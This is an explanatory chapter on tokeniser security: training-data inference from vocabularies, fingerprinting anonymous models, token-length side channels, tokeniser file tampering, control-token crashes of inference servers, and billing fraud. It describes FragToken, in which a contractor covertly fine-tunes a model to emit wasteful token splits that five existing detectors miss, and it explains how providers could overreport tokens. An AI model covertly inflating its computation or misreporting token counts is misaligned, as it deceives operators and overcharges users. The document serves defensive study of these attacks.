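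A filter and a model can split the same text into different tokens. *Unvalidated Trust* proposes regular tests to check that both tokenisers treat invisible and look-alike characters the same way. A developer could also build the filter on the main model's tokeniser, but would have to train the filter with that vocabulary from the start. A small filter that shared the tokeniser would still lack the main model's ability to understand encoded text.

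Checking the reply covers some of these cases. If a model decodes a disguised request and answers in plain language, the filter can check the answer even if it couldn't decode the request. The reply may also be encoded or contain hidden characters, so it needs the same cleaning and CPT check as the prompt. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) tests this kind of cleaning on model output by applying NFC and then removing invisible formatting characters. It tests clean replies as well as ones with hidden messages, to measure how much the cleaning harms ordinary text.

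## What can outsiders learn from a tokeniser?

Many developers publish a model's tokeniser even when they keep its weights and training data secret. Customers pay by the token, so they can use the tokeniser to estimate a bill in advance. But the vocabulary also contains evidence about the text the developer built it from. Token counts can help identify a model whose maker is anonymous, and token lengths can expose part of a private conversation to someone watching encrypted traffic.

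### The order of the merges

BPE always merges the most frequent pair next, so the order of the merge rules depends on the text the developer trained the tokeniser on. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break. That pair is rare in prose but ends most lines in many programming languages, so the text must have included a lot of code.

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a tokeniser's whole merge list to estimate how much of each kind of text was in its training data. An outsider needs the merge list and a sample of each kind of text, but not the developer's own data.

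Suppose a developer trained a tokeniser on a mixture of English prose and Python code, and let α be the share of English. An outsider takes a sample of each and counts how many times certain pairs occur per 1,000 bytes. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Pair | English | Python |
|---|---|---|
| t+h | 25 | 5 |
| r+e | 15 | 20 |
| th+e (once t+h has merged) | 19 | 4 |
| i+n | 16 | 11 |

The first three merges in the published list are t+h, r+e and th+e. For t+h to come first, it had to be at least as frequent in the mixture as r+e:

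25α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 15α + 20(1 − α)

This gives α ≥ 0.6. The second merge was r+e rather than th+e, so α ≤ 0.8. The third was th+e rather than i+n, so α ≥ 0.7. English therefore made up between 70% and 80% of the text. With equal amounts of English and Python, r+e would have come first.

The same reasoning works for any number of sources. Let αᵢ be the share of source i, and let cᵢ(p) be the frequency of pair p in that source after all the earlier merges. If the tokeniser merged pair m next, then

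Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p), for every other pair p.

Each merge gives one inequality for every pair it was chosen over, and the shares must add up to one. Finding the shares then means solving a linear program, a standard type of problem in which the goal and the constraints are sums of the unknowns, each multiplied by a fixed number.

The outsider's samples never match the developer's text exactly, so some inequalities will conflict. A fourth merge in the example might require α ≥ 0.82, which is impossible if α is at most 0.8. Hayase and colleagues therefore add an allowance to each inequality, with one number for the merge and one for the competing pair. The program finds the shares that need the smallest total allowance.

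A real vocabulary can produce tens of billions of inequalities. The program starts with equal shares, finds inequalities that they violate, and solves the problem with only those. It repeats this until the solution satisfies all the inequalities. For commercial tokenisers, this took up to a day.

### How accurate are the estimates?

For each setting, Hayase and colleagues tested the method on 100 tokenisers they had trained on known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error in a language's share was about 0.015 percentage points. A simpler method, which counts the vocabulary's tokens in each language, was typically off by about 5 points. Their method's typical error rose to about 1.3 points when the sources were books, academic papers, Wikipedia, other web pages and code, because English sources share most of their words.

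These tests were easier than a real case because the samples came from the same collections as the tokenisers' training text. When the researchers trained tokenisers on web pages in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia, the typical error grew about a hundredfold, to 1.7 points. The estimates were still accurate enough to tell a mostly English tokeniser from a multilingual one.

The table gives their estimates for some published tokenisers.

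| Tokeniser | English | Other languages | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 34.2% | 3.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 82.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% |
| Gemma | 45.7% | 28.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 38.8% | 3.7% | 57.5% |

For GPT-4o, the non-English share rose to 39.0%, and 68 languages each made up at least 0.1% of the text. Meta built Llama 3's tokeniser by copying the 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokeniser and adding 27,744 of its own. The added merges fit a mixture of 48.5% non-English text and 30.2% code, so Meta probably added them mainly to cover more languages.

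Some of these results agree with what developers have disclosed. OpenAI filtered GPT-2's training text to keep only English, and GPT-NeoX's developers trained it on a public collection whose contents broadly match the estimate. The figures for Claude were new, since Anthropic had published very little about its training data. Anthropic kept Claude 3's tokeniser private, so outsiders cannot apply the method to it directly.

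The estimates for books are less certain. Books appeared to make up between 7% and 26% of the training text for every tokeniser in the study. For the first Llama, the estimate was 23.1%, although Meta reported only 4.5% for the model's own training data. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokeniser on a mixture with more books. Alternatively, the outsiders' sample of web pages may have been unrepresentative. If a developer selected well-written pages, the pair counts in those pages could be closer to those of books than to those of a general web crawl.

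### Was a particular dataset included?

A company or an author may want to know whether a developer trained a model on their text. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had unlawfully used Reddit users' data to train its models. Researchers call this kind of question membership inference. They usually study it by examining a model's output, but a fair test would require training a large model from scratch. Training a tokeniser takes much less computation, so Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence in tokenisers in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*.

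Researchers test whether a whole dataset, rather than a single sentence, was used to train a tokeniser. They train two groups of "shadow" tokenisers on samples of similar web text, one group with the dataset and one without it, and compare both groups with the published tokeniser.

Comparing the full order of merges did not work well. Adding one dataset changes the rank of most tokens very little, because common words dominate the counts. A better method discards every token that occurs in both groups of vocabularies, which leaves the tokens that depend on the dataset. It then measures the overlap between these and the published vocabulary with the Jaccard index:

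J(A, B) = (number of tokens in both A and B) / (number of tokens in A or B)

Suppose a shadow tokeniser trained with the dataset has 50 distinctive tokens left, the published one has 60, and they share 30. The index is 30/80, or 0.375. If a shadow tokeniser trained without the dataset also has 50 left but shares only five with the published one, its index is 5/105, or about 0.05. A gap this large suggests that the developer used the dataset.

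Tong and colleagues tested this on real web data, using tokenisers they had trained to resemble commercial ones. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the method had an AUC of 0.771, meaning that about 77% of the time it scores a dataset that was in the training text higher than one that was not. Guessing would give 50%. A faster version that needs only one shadow tokeniser reached 0.740. Both figures are well above chance but too low for a single result to settle a dispute.

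Large datasets were easier to detect than small ones, and larger vocabularies leaked more information because they have room for rarer strings. A developer can reduce the leak by removing infrequent tokens from the vocabulary, but ordinary text then takes more tokens, and the method can still detect large datasets.

Even a correct result applies only to the tokeniser's training text, which may differ from the model's. Tong and colleagues argue that the first is typically representative of the second, and they give the token "davidjl" as an example of how a vocabulary can expose the use of a Reddit user's data. But GPT-4 has trouble reading that token, which suggests that the model saw very little of the user's text. The token is therefore good evidence that OpenAI used the user's posts to build its vocabulary, but weak evidence that it trained GPT-4 on them.

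### What odd entries disclose

A strange vocabulary entry can be informative without statistical analysis. Finke found phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites in the gpt-oss vocabulary. These phrases must have been frequent in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary, although a few repetitive pages could account for them, as in StarCoder2.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, looked for traces of training data in the output embeddings of three models. This requires the model's weights as well as its tokeniser, so it works only on open-weight models. The method, singular value decomposition, rewrites the embedding table W as a sum of simpler tables:

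W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the model's internal state, and the matching u has one number for every token. When the internal state points along v, the tokens with the highest numbers in u gain the most probability. Miyashita listed the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions.

In gpt-oss-120b, the lists included punctuation, software terms and Chinese characters. Gemma 2 2B's most tightly grouped list consisted of English words printed with the long s (ſ), which went out of use around 1800. Miyashita concludes that Google's training data included many digitised old documents. Several lists from Qwen2.5 1.5B contained words that Miyashita considered unfit to print. These words appeared in both the base model and the chat version, so chat training had not removed them.

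The old spellings must have been fairly common in the text used to build Gemma's vocabulary, but it is harder to judge how much old print the model itself was trained on. A tight group of embeddings could mean that the model learned these words well, but the output embeddings of under-trained tokens also end up close together.

### Identifying an anonymous model

Companies sometimes test a new model in public under a made-up name before releasing it. On 6 February 2026, an anonymous model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Outsiders could not inspect its tokeniser, but OpenRouter reported how many tokens each request used.

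In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, the blogger davedean (2026) used these token counts to work out which tokeniser Pony Alpha had. A single count is of little use because it includes hidden instructions and markup of unknown length, but subtracting one count from another removes that unknown part. If the count is 2,014 tokens for "Hello" and 2,018 for "Hello elephant", the extra word takes four. An investigator can then run the same text through published tokenisers and see which ones give the same number.

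The table shows five of the 17 pieces of text in the test.

| Text | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen 2.5 | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 15-digit number | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| "Hello world" in Russian | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A short Chinese phrase | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Two control tokens used by GLM, typed as text | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Three emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

The long number works well because Qwen splits it into single digits and Llama 3 into groups of three, while GLM-4 does neither.

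GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched on 16 of the 17 texts, and Qwen came second with 11. Six texts could not distinguish the four tokenisers because all four gave the same count. On the other 11, GLM-4 matched ten times and its rivals four or five times. The emoji were the only mismatch, which davedean took as a sign that Zhipu had slightly updated the tokeniser, and davedean concluded that Pony Alpha was probably the forthcoming GLM-5. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, other evidence supported this: Pony Alpha called itself GLM in reply to certain prompts, and its appearance fitted Zhipu's release schedule.

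The counts for the control tokens also suggest a security flaw. The two typed names would have taken more than two tokens if special parsing had been off, so the service had probably turned them into real control tokens.

Another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026. According to 凤凰网's *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, someone ran the same kind of test on it, comparing ten models' token counts on 11 test texts. Ox Alpha's counts matched GLM's on all 11, and no other company's model matched on more than four. On a test with numbers, Ox Alpha and GLM both used 29 tokens, while DeepSeek used 98.

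Some people instead thought Ox Alpha was Xiaomi's MiMo, partly because the two seemed to share a reported tokeniser error. One shared error is much weaker evidence than 11 matching counts. Ox Alpha also accepted almost the same restricted set of options as GLM-5.3, which had adopted them two days before Ox Alpha appeared.

On 27 August Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, confirmed that it had developed Ox Alpha and launched it as GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). It also released the weights, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports.

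The token counts had pointed to the right company but could not have proved it. Anyone can reuse a published tokeniser, as Meta did with OpenAI's merges, and anyone can run an open-weight model on their own servers under another name. As davedean notes, the method identifies a family of tokenisers, so it cannot distinguish between two models that share one. A clear mismatch is more conclusive because, if the service reports its counts honestly, it rules out an unmodified copy of a known tokeniser.

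Glitch tokens can sometimes help identify a particular model, because two models with the same vocabulary can react to them differently. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* compared the reactions of several GPT-3 models. OpenAI's Instruct models, which were further trained to follow instructions, still reacted like the models they were built from, and this was enough to match several of them to their base models.

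### Token lengths in encrypted traffic

Chat services usually stream a reply, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the contents of the packets but not their size. If each packet carries one token plus a fixed overhead, anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can subtract the overhead to get the token's length.

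The six tokens of "tiktoken is great!" are 1, 3, 4, 3, 6 and 1 bytes long. With 90 bytes of overhead, the packets would be 91, 93, 94, 93, 96 and 91 bytes long. Many other texts would produce the same sequence, so the lengths alone do not identify the sentence.

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to guess an assistant's replies from the lengths of their tokens. The model used neighbouring sentences as context, which left fewer plausible readings of the next one. They also trained it on typical replies from the assistant under attack, because assistants reuse many phrases. The method accurately reconstructed 29% of the replies and correctly inferred the topic of 55%. It worked on traffic from OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers found the same leak at many other companies.

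The attack recovers the assistant's replies, not the user's messages, but a reply often repeats the question or makes it obvious. Even the topic can be sensitive if someone is asking about an illness or a legal problem.

One remedy is padding, which adds meaningless bytes to each packet. If a service pads every token to 16 bytes, all six packets in the example become 106 bytes long. The text then takes up 96 bytes instead of 18, a small increase compared with the 540 bytes of overhead. Padding hides the length of any token up to 16 bytes, but the observer can still count the packets and measure the time between them.

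Batching, the other common remedy, sends several tokens together. In groups of three, the example becomes two packets with 8 and 10 bytes of text, so the observer learns only the total length of each group. But the reply then arrives in bursts. At 50 tokens a second, the user would wait a fifth of a second for each group of ten.

Batching alone is not enough to hide the topic of a user's prompt. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a study from Microsoft, inferred the topic from the sequence of packet sizes and the time between packets, even with providers that group tokens. The attack does not try to recover the words, so it can work with much less precise information than Weiss and colleagues needed.

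Timing can leak information in several ways. *Whisper Leak* cites earlier work by Carlini and Nasr on techniques that speed up a model, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. With these techniques, predictable text arrives faster than surprising text, regardless of packet size. Another earlier attack estimated the number of tokens in a reply from the total response time.

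To hide these patterns as well, a service could send packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals, filling them with padding when the model has nothing ready. An observer would then learn little more than how long the reply took. The service would have to send packets slowly enough for the model to keep up, so users would lose some of the speed of streaming.

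## What happens if a tokeniser is tampered with or overloaded?

A model's tokeniser usually ships beside its weights as a plain text file that pairs each token with a number. This file is easy to edit by hand, unlike the billions of numbers in the weights. The model looks up its embeddings by number, so changing a pairing changes which word it receives. The weights themselves don't change, so they still pass any integrity check.

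### Changing what a number means

NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* uses the instruction "deny all unauthorized users" as an example. In the tokeniser of BERT, an older language model, "deny" has the number 9772 and "allow" has 3499. If someone edits the tokeniser's file so that "deny" also has the number 3499, the model receives "allow all unauthorized users" when the user types "deny all unauthorized users". BERT's tokeniser does not use byte-level BPE, but the files of GPT-style tokenisers also list a number for each token.

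Tampering can also corrupt the output. The model may correctly answer "deny" by producing token 9772, which the altered file maps to "allow", so the wrong word appears on the screen.

An attacker first needs permission to change the file, the folder where a program caches it, or the online repository it comes from. The attack is therefore likely to follow another break-in or to happen while a developer is packaging the software. NVIDIA points out that an intruder can edit a text file much more precisely than they can edit model weights, and that hundreds of models derived from the same original may share one tokeniser.

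A less conspicuous edit could waste tokens. If someone deleted the merge rule for "low" from the four-word vocabulary, "lowest" would become lo + w + est, three tokens instead of two. *When Tokenizers Drift*, by the security company TrendAI, warns that the same text may take two or three times as many tokens after a tokeniser changes, whether by accident or because of an attack.

### Checking the file

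A program can detect an altered file by computing its hash, a short number that changes if any byte of the file changes. OpenAI's tiktoken library lists the expected hash of each public vocabulary file and rejects a download whose hash does not match.

Developers who load their own vocabulary files do not get this protection automatically. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.tokenizers._tiktoken*, part of a library for fine-tuning models, loads a vocabulary file through tiktoken without supplying an expected hash, so tiktoken has nothing to compare the file with.

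NVIDIA recommends tracking tokeniser versions, auditing them, and verifying the files when the program runs. An earlier check is not enough, because an attacker could later point the program to a different cache folder. The expected hash must also be stored where the attacker cannot edit it.

Encoding a text and decoding it again can miss tampering. The table shows what happens if someone swaps the numbers for "deny" and "allow".

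| | Original file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|
| Number for "deny" | 9772 | 3499 |
| Word the model receives | deny | allow |
| Number decoded with the same file | deny | deny |
| Number decoded with a trusted copy of the original | deny | allow |

Decoding with the altered file reverses the error it introduced during encoding, so only the trusted copy reveals the problem. For the same reason, a log that contains only text may be useless to investigators. NVIDIA advises logging token-level activity too.

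### Text that takes too long to encode

An intact tokeniser can still become a bottleneck if its merging algorithm is slow. The simplest program examines every adjacent pair in a chunk again after each merge. A chunk of n bytes may need up to n − 1 merges, so the number of pairs to examine is at most

(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

That is 45 for a ten-byte chunk and about 50 million for a 10,000-byte chunk. The same 10,000 bytes split into 1,000 ten-byte chunks need at most 45,000. This growth is O(n²), meaning that doubling a chunk's length can roughly quadruple the work.

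Ordinary text rarely causes trouble because its chunks are short. *What Makes LLM Tokenization Slow?* reports that GPT-2's pattern split the first 32 KiB of *Moby-Dick* into chunks averaging 4.29 bytes, with a maximum of 17. In 8 MiB of source code, the longest chunk was 89 bytes. But a long run of letters without spaces or punctuation, such as a genetic sequence or text sent to overload the server, forms a single chunk.

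A better method keeps the possible merges in a priority queue, a data structure that quickly returns the one with the lowest rank. Each merge creates at most two new pairs, so the program adds those to the queue instead of rescanning the whole chunk. The running time is then O(n log n), which grows only slightly faster than the length of the text.

The queue's overhead makes it slower for short chunks. In the programmer's tests, it increased the time for the *Moby-Dick* passage from 7.01 to 9.25 milliseconds. OpenAI's tiktoken uses a queue only for chunks of at least 100 bytes.

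*Incremental BPE Tokenization* (Jiang and Gong, 2026) reduces the worst case further, to O(n log² t), where t is the length of the longest token. Since t is fixed for a given vocabulary, this bound grows in direct proportion to the length of the text. The method produces the same tokens as standard BPE and was up to about three times as fast as Hugging Face's tokenizers library.

Some libraries also limit how much text they encode at once. Torchtune cuts text into pieces of at most 400,000 characters, and splits any run of more than 25,000 visible characters or spaces. With the simple method, a run of 400,000 English letters could require about 80 billion pair checks. Splitting it into 16 pieces lowers this to about 5 billion, which is still a lot. Each cut can also change the tokens around it, as ending a prompt in the middle of a word does.

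The pre-tokenisation pattern can also be slow, because some patterns make a program try many matches for the same text. The tokeniser library *fastokens 0.3.1* lets developers limit this work and returns an error if a match reaches the limit. The limit also helps against tampering, since the pattern is usually in the tokeniser file and an attacker could replace it with a slow one.

A server can avoid much of the problem by rejecting oversized requests before it encodes them. In byte-level BPE, every token made from ordinary text covers at least one byte, so a limit of 100,000 bytes also caps the text at 100,000 tokens. A separate limit on unbroken runs of characters would still be useful.

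Encoding is normally a small part of the computation needed to run a model. But in *tokenizers v1*, which introduces speed measurements for Hugging Face's library, Zucker (2026) argues that encoding matters more as models get faster and servers handle many requests at once or process long inputs repeatedly. Some services also encode the same prompt several times, for example to estimate its cost and then to choose a model to answer it.

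### Control tokens that crash a server

A short message can do more damage than a long one if it contains the wrong control token. Ding, Xu and colleagues reported in *Token Injection*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat Europe security conference, that ordinary text input could crash several inference servers, the programs that run models for users.

The crashes involved models that accept pictures or video as well as text. When a user attaches a picture, the server puts a placeholder token in the sequence to mark where the picture belongs. When a user's text contained the name of a placeholder, some servers turned it into the real token and then looked for a picture that did not exist.

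In vLLM, one such request stopped the whole engine. In TensorRT-LLM, one request corrupted the server's internal state and a second crashed the process. Ollama tried to access memory outside the permitted range. One server may handle hundreds of users, so a crash can interrupt all of them. According to the abstract of the talk *Token Injection*, an attacker did not need to log in.

By the time of the talk, vLLM, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had fixed the problem. The developers of SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama and Hugging Face's TGI had not responded to reports sent in August 2025, although they may have fixed it since. MLX's developers did not consider it a vulnerability, and Meta believed that users could only disrupt their own service.

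Ding and colleagues also looked for a way to read or change other users' conversations, using a program that automatically tries many inputs. They found none, but they tested from the outside and think a closer study is needed. The harm they confirmed was mainly loss of service.

The direct remedy is to encode users' text with special-token parsing turned off. Ding and colleagues found that almost no open models had Hugging Face's built-in protection turned on, and that inference servers could not start with it on. A server should also check that the number of placeholders matches the number of attachments, and reject only the faulty request if the numbers differ.

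### Models that waste tokens

An attacker can also make a model use more computation without changing its tokeniser. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FragToken*, consider a company that pays an outside contractor to fine-tune a model. The contractor secretly trains it to write ordinary answers in non-canonical tokens. The text looks normal, but the server has to run the model once for every extra token.

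In one example, the altered model uses 19 tokens to write "She is as beautiful as a rainbow.", while the canonical tokenisation uses eight. Wang and colleagues tested four models on mathematics, everyday physics and science questions. The table shows the average number of tokens relative to the canonical tokenisation of the same text, and accuracy before and after the attack.

| Model | Relative number of tokens | Average accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
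|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 81.9% → 80.4% | 84.5% → 78.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.99 | 68.7% → 75.4% | 81.7% → 78.7% |
| Falcon3 7B | 2.09 | 83.6% → 82.1% | 88.7% → 83.9% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 2.23 | 82.3% → 81.6% | 79.9% → 74.7% |

Mathematics scores fell by 3 to 6 points, which the averages don't show. OLMo's average went up mainly because its score on the science questions rose from 50.6% to 71.2%. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama to split its answers as finely as possible, it used 4.11 times as many tokens, but its mathematics score fell to 58.0%, a drop that a company would be more likely to notice.

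In a separate test with 50 requests, the altered Llama produced 2.56 times as many tokens as the original and took 2.44 times as long, even though its answers were 10.3% shorter. FragToken increases the computation needed for everyone's requests, whereas most earlier attacks of this kind do so only when the attacker sends a special prompt, so their effect shrinks when most requests come from ordinary users.

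Wang and colleagues tried five existing checks, which look for signs such as strange prompts and repetitive answers. Together, the checks flagged 18% of the altered model's exchanges and 22% of the original's, so they did not help detect the alteration. Two of them re-encoded the start of the answer before analysing it, which removed the evidence.

A company that runs its own model could expose the attack by comparing each answer with its canonical tokenisation:

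1. Record the token numbers the model produces, leaving out control tokens.
2. Decode them to text.
3. Encode the text again with a trusted copy of the tokeniser.
4. Divide the first number of tokens by the second.

The rainbow sentence gives 19/8, or about 2.4. Wang and colleagues use this ratio to measure the attack, and the unaltered models averaged 1.00. They did not include the ratio among the five defences, but it should easily separate the altered models from the originals.

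An occasional non-canonical token is harmless, so the company should watch the average ratio over many answers. An attacker could train a model to stay below the alarm threshold, but it would then waste fewer tokens. With a threshold of 1.05, for instance, unusual splits could raise the average by only about 5% before setting off the alarm.

### Paying by the token

Customers who use a model over the internet usually cannot run this check reliably, because they do not see how the model generated the text. Their bill depends on the number of tokens the provider reports. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, Dam + ascus. The provider could report four tokens, Da + ma + s + cus, and charge twice as much for the same answer.

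Competition can strengthen the temptation to overreport tokens. A provider could advertise a price per token 20% below a rival's and report 25% more tokens, which brings the bill back to the rival's level (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). It would look cheaper and could attract more customers.

If the tokeniser is public, a customer can re-encode the answer and compare the token count with the one billed. But a higher billed count does not prove dishonesty, because models sometimes produce non-canonical tokens, and a model altered like those in the FragToken experiments would do so constantly. A provider could also publish a different tokeniser from the one it uses. Customers have even less evidence when a model's reasoning is hidden, since they pay for text they never see.

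Artola Velasco and colleagues considered requiring providers to publish the probability of each token. Many services use top-p sampling, which chooses from the smallest set of most probable next tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If a reported token falls outside that set, the model could not have produced it. Finding the longest split that passes this test is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

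However, a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. A simple program found splits that passed the test and raised the number of billable tokens from Llama 3.2 1B by up to 11.2% with p = 0.99, 1.8% with p = 0.95 and 0.28% with p = 0.90. These results used a high-randomness setting, which makes more unusual tokens plausible. The research shows that this fraud is possible, but gives no evidence that any provider has committed it.

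Their preferred remedy is to charge by the character. To remove the incentive to misreport, every split of a text must cost the same, including the split into single characters. If the bill is a sum of token prices, each token must cost as much as its characters combined. The simplest way to do this is to charge the same amount for every character.

A provider can set a price per character by multiplying its current price per token by the average number of tokens per character. If it charges $10 per million tokens and text averages 0.25 tokens per character, the new price is $2.50 per million characters.

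The provider's costs still depend on tokens, so its profit would vary. If generating a million tokens costs $6, the provider normally makes a $4 profit on them. But if an answer has only two characters per token, a million tokens contain two million characters and bring in $5, so the provider loses $1. In the experiments with Llama 3.2 1B, a provider with an average profit margin of 40% still made a profit on 93.3% of answers. The losses tended to come from languages that need more tokens per character.

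Charging by the character would also change who pays for an attack like FragToken. Under the current system, a provider can pass the extra cost on to its customers without misreporting anything. With a price per character, the provider would bear that cost and so have a good reason to compare its model's output with the canonical tokenisation. The provider could still raise bills by making the model wordier, but customers could see the extra words in the answer.

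## Would a different tokeniser, or none, remove these weaknesses?

A developer training a new model can use alternatives to ordinary byte-level BPE. Some restrict the merges that BPE can learn, and others let a token cover several words. Some models read bytes directly, without a vocabulary of merged tokens.

### Keeping characters whole

Ordinary byte-level BPE can join a complete character to the first bytes of the next one, which is how a Thai vocabulary comes to contain many tokens that mix whole and partial characters. Land and Arnett tested a rule that forbids this. Under the rule, BPE can join the bytes of one character from left to right, and it can join complete characters to each other, but it cannot, for example, join a space to the first byte of a Thai letter.

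They trained a tokeniser for each of 12 languages, with and without the rule. The rule cut the average number of mixed tokens from 5,193 to 183 with the o200k splitting pattern, and from 1,678 to 209 with the older cl100k pattern. It also slightly reduced the number of tokens needed to encode text. The vocabulary still needs tokens that hold only part of a character, so a model can still write an invalid sequence.

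Land and Arnett's other proposal, SCRIPT-BPE, replaces UTF-8 bytes as the starting point. It sorts Unicode's characters into 468 blocks by script and type, then writes each character as two tokens, one for its block and one for its position in the block. An English letter and a Chinese character both start as two tokens, whereas UTF-8 would use one byte for the letter and three for the Chinese character. Combined with the whole-character rule, SCRIPT-BPE left no mixed tokens.

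SCRIPT-BPE barely changes how many tokens a language needs. With the o200k pattern, Chinese took 0.626 tokens per character from either starting point, and English took 0.215. Merging evidently removes most of the initial disadvantage for common characters, so SCRIPT-BPE should mainly help with rare ones. A model could also produce a block token without a matching position token, which would be SCRIPT-BPE's version of a broken character. Land and Arnett did not train a language model with either change, leaving that to later work.

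### Removing tokens that models never learn

Under-trained tokens include leftovers from merging and strings that one repetitive source put into the vocabulary. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) removes leftovers with a method adapted from PickyBPE. After each merge, the program calculates what share of each part's occurrences the merge used up, and deletes the part from the vocabulary if that share is above 90%.

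In the four-word corpus, merging "es" with "t" uses up all nine occurrences of "es", so the program deletes "es". It deletes "lo", "ne" and "new" for the same reason. It keeps "est" because the merge that forms "newest" uses up only six of its nine occurrences. The four deleted tokens are the ones that ordinary BPE left unused.

The drawback is that encoding becomes more complicated. The tokeniser still has to build "es" on the way to "est", but must split it again in a word like "ones", which standard BPE software can't do. In one comparison, PickyBPE took more than 100 times as long as ordinary BPE to encode the same text, although much of that gap may come from how the program was written.

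In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) change only how the tokeniser learns its merges, not how it encodes text. They work on tokenisers for computer code, where a single project can repeat its own odd names thousands of times. StarCoder2's long token of placeholder Latin contains a typo, so another project that used the same passage without the typo would not produce that token.

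Ordinary BPE ranks a pair by its frequency, F. Their most effective version ranks it by

F × log R × L

where R is the number of repositories (separate software projects) that contain the pair and L is the number of programming languages. Suppose one pair occurs 10,000 times in a single repository, and another occurs 500 times across 100 repositories and five languages. Ordinary BPE would merge the first pair first. Under the new formula the first pair scores zero, because log 1 = 0, and the second scores 500 × 4.6 × 5, or about 11,500.

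Chizhov and colleagues trained small models, with 100 million parameters, on vocabularies built in each way. They then ran Land and Bartolo's repetition test on the 646 most suspicious tokens in each vocabulary. The test found 640 under-trained tokens with ordinary BPE and 44 with the new formula. The true total for ordinary BPE is probably higher, because almost every token on its shortlist failed. The 44 were mostly fragments like "OOLEAN" and "trieve", which the tokeniser needs to build "BOOLEAN" and "retrieve". The new vocabulary also compressed unseen code slightly better, at 3.64 bytes per token instead of 3.62.

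This is the best-measured fix for under-trained tokens, and it works with existing software. It should also leak less about the training data, because membership tests use strings peculiar to one source. But the experiment drew the tokeniser's text and the model's text from the same collection, so a developer who borrowed the vocabulary for a model trained on different text could still end up with many under-trained tokens. Chizhov and colleagues also tested only code. They think the repository count would work for ordinary prose, with books or documents in place of repositories, but advise against using the language count there.

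### Tokens longer than a word

Pre-tokenisation normally stops a token from covering more than one word. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) presents a tokeniser that first learns ordinary tokens up to a chosen vocabulary size, then also merges across spaces, so common phrases can become single tokens. "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." takes 13 tokens with ordinary BPE and seven with SuperBPE. Allowing merges across spaces from the start works less well, because BPE then wastes early merges on tokens that join the end of one word to the beginning of the next.

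"SuperBPE: Space Travel for Language Models" compared a BPE model with a SuperBPE model. Both had 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, and both were trained with the same amount of computation. The SuperBPE model averaged 43.8% over 30 tasks, against 39.8% for the BPE model, and needed 27% less computation to run. Nearly all of the improvement came from multiple-choice tests, where the average gain was 9.7 points. On the other 18 tasks, the average gain works out at about 0.3 points. The only statistically significant loss was on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.6%.

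BoundlessBPE, the main proposal of Schmidt and colleagues, learns both kinds of token in a single stage. It can join two neighbouring chunks once each has become a single token, so "To be or not to be" becomes "To be", " or not" and " to be". Together with the deletion rule, this raised bytes per token by about 20%. More than 97.5% of the vocabulary appeared in text the tokeniser had not learned from, compared with 82% to 95% for ordinary tokenisers. On unseen code, however, Chizhov and colleagues found that BoundlessBPE averaged 3.56 bytes per token, slightly fewer than the 3.62 of ordinary BPE. Long tokens can overfit to one project, as long variable names do.

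Phrases may still be a better use of the last part of a large vocabulary than increasingly rare word fragments. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) compares two tokenisers for Indian languages, English and code that share their first 180,000 tokens. One fills its last 20,000 places mainly with phrases and the other with more subwords. In models with a billion parameters, the paper reports "far fewer" likely glitch tokens among the phrases. This is weaker evidence than the drop from 640 to 44, because the paper plots the results without giving a total, examines at most the 400 tokens whose embeddings are closest to those of unused tokens, and does not prompt the model to confirm that they are glitch tokens.

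Longer tokens would extend the prompt-boundary problem to English prompts that end with a complete word. If "By the way" is one token, a prompt that ends with "By the" splits that token. Such tokens can also run from one sentence into the next. Rana and colleagues found that this could destabilise a model's output, and solved it by forbidding merges across sentence boundaries.

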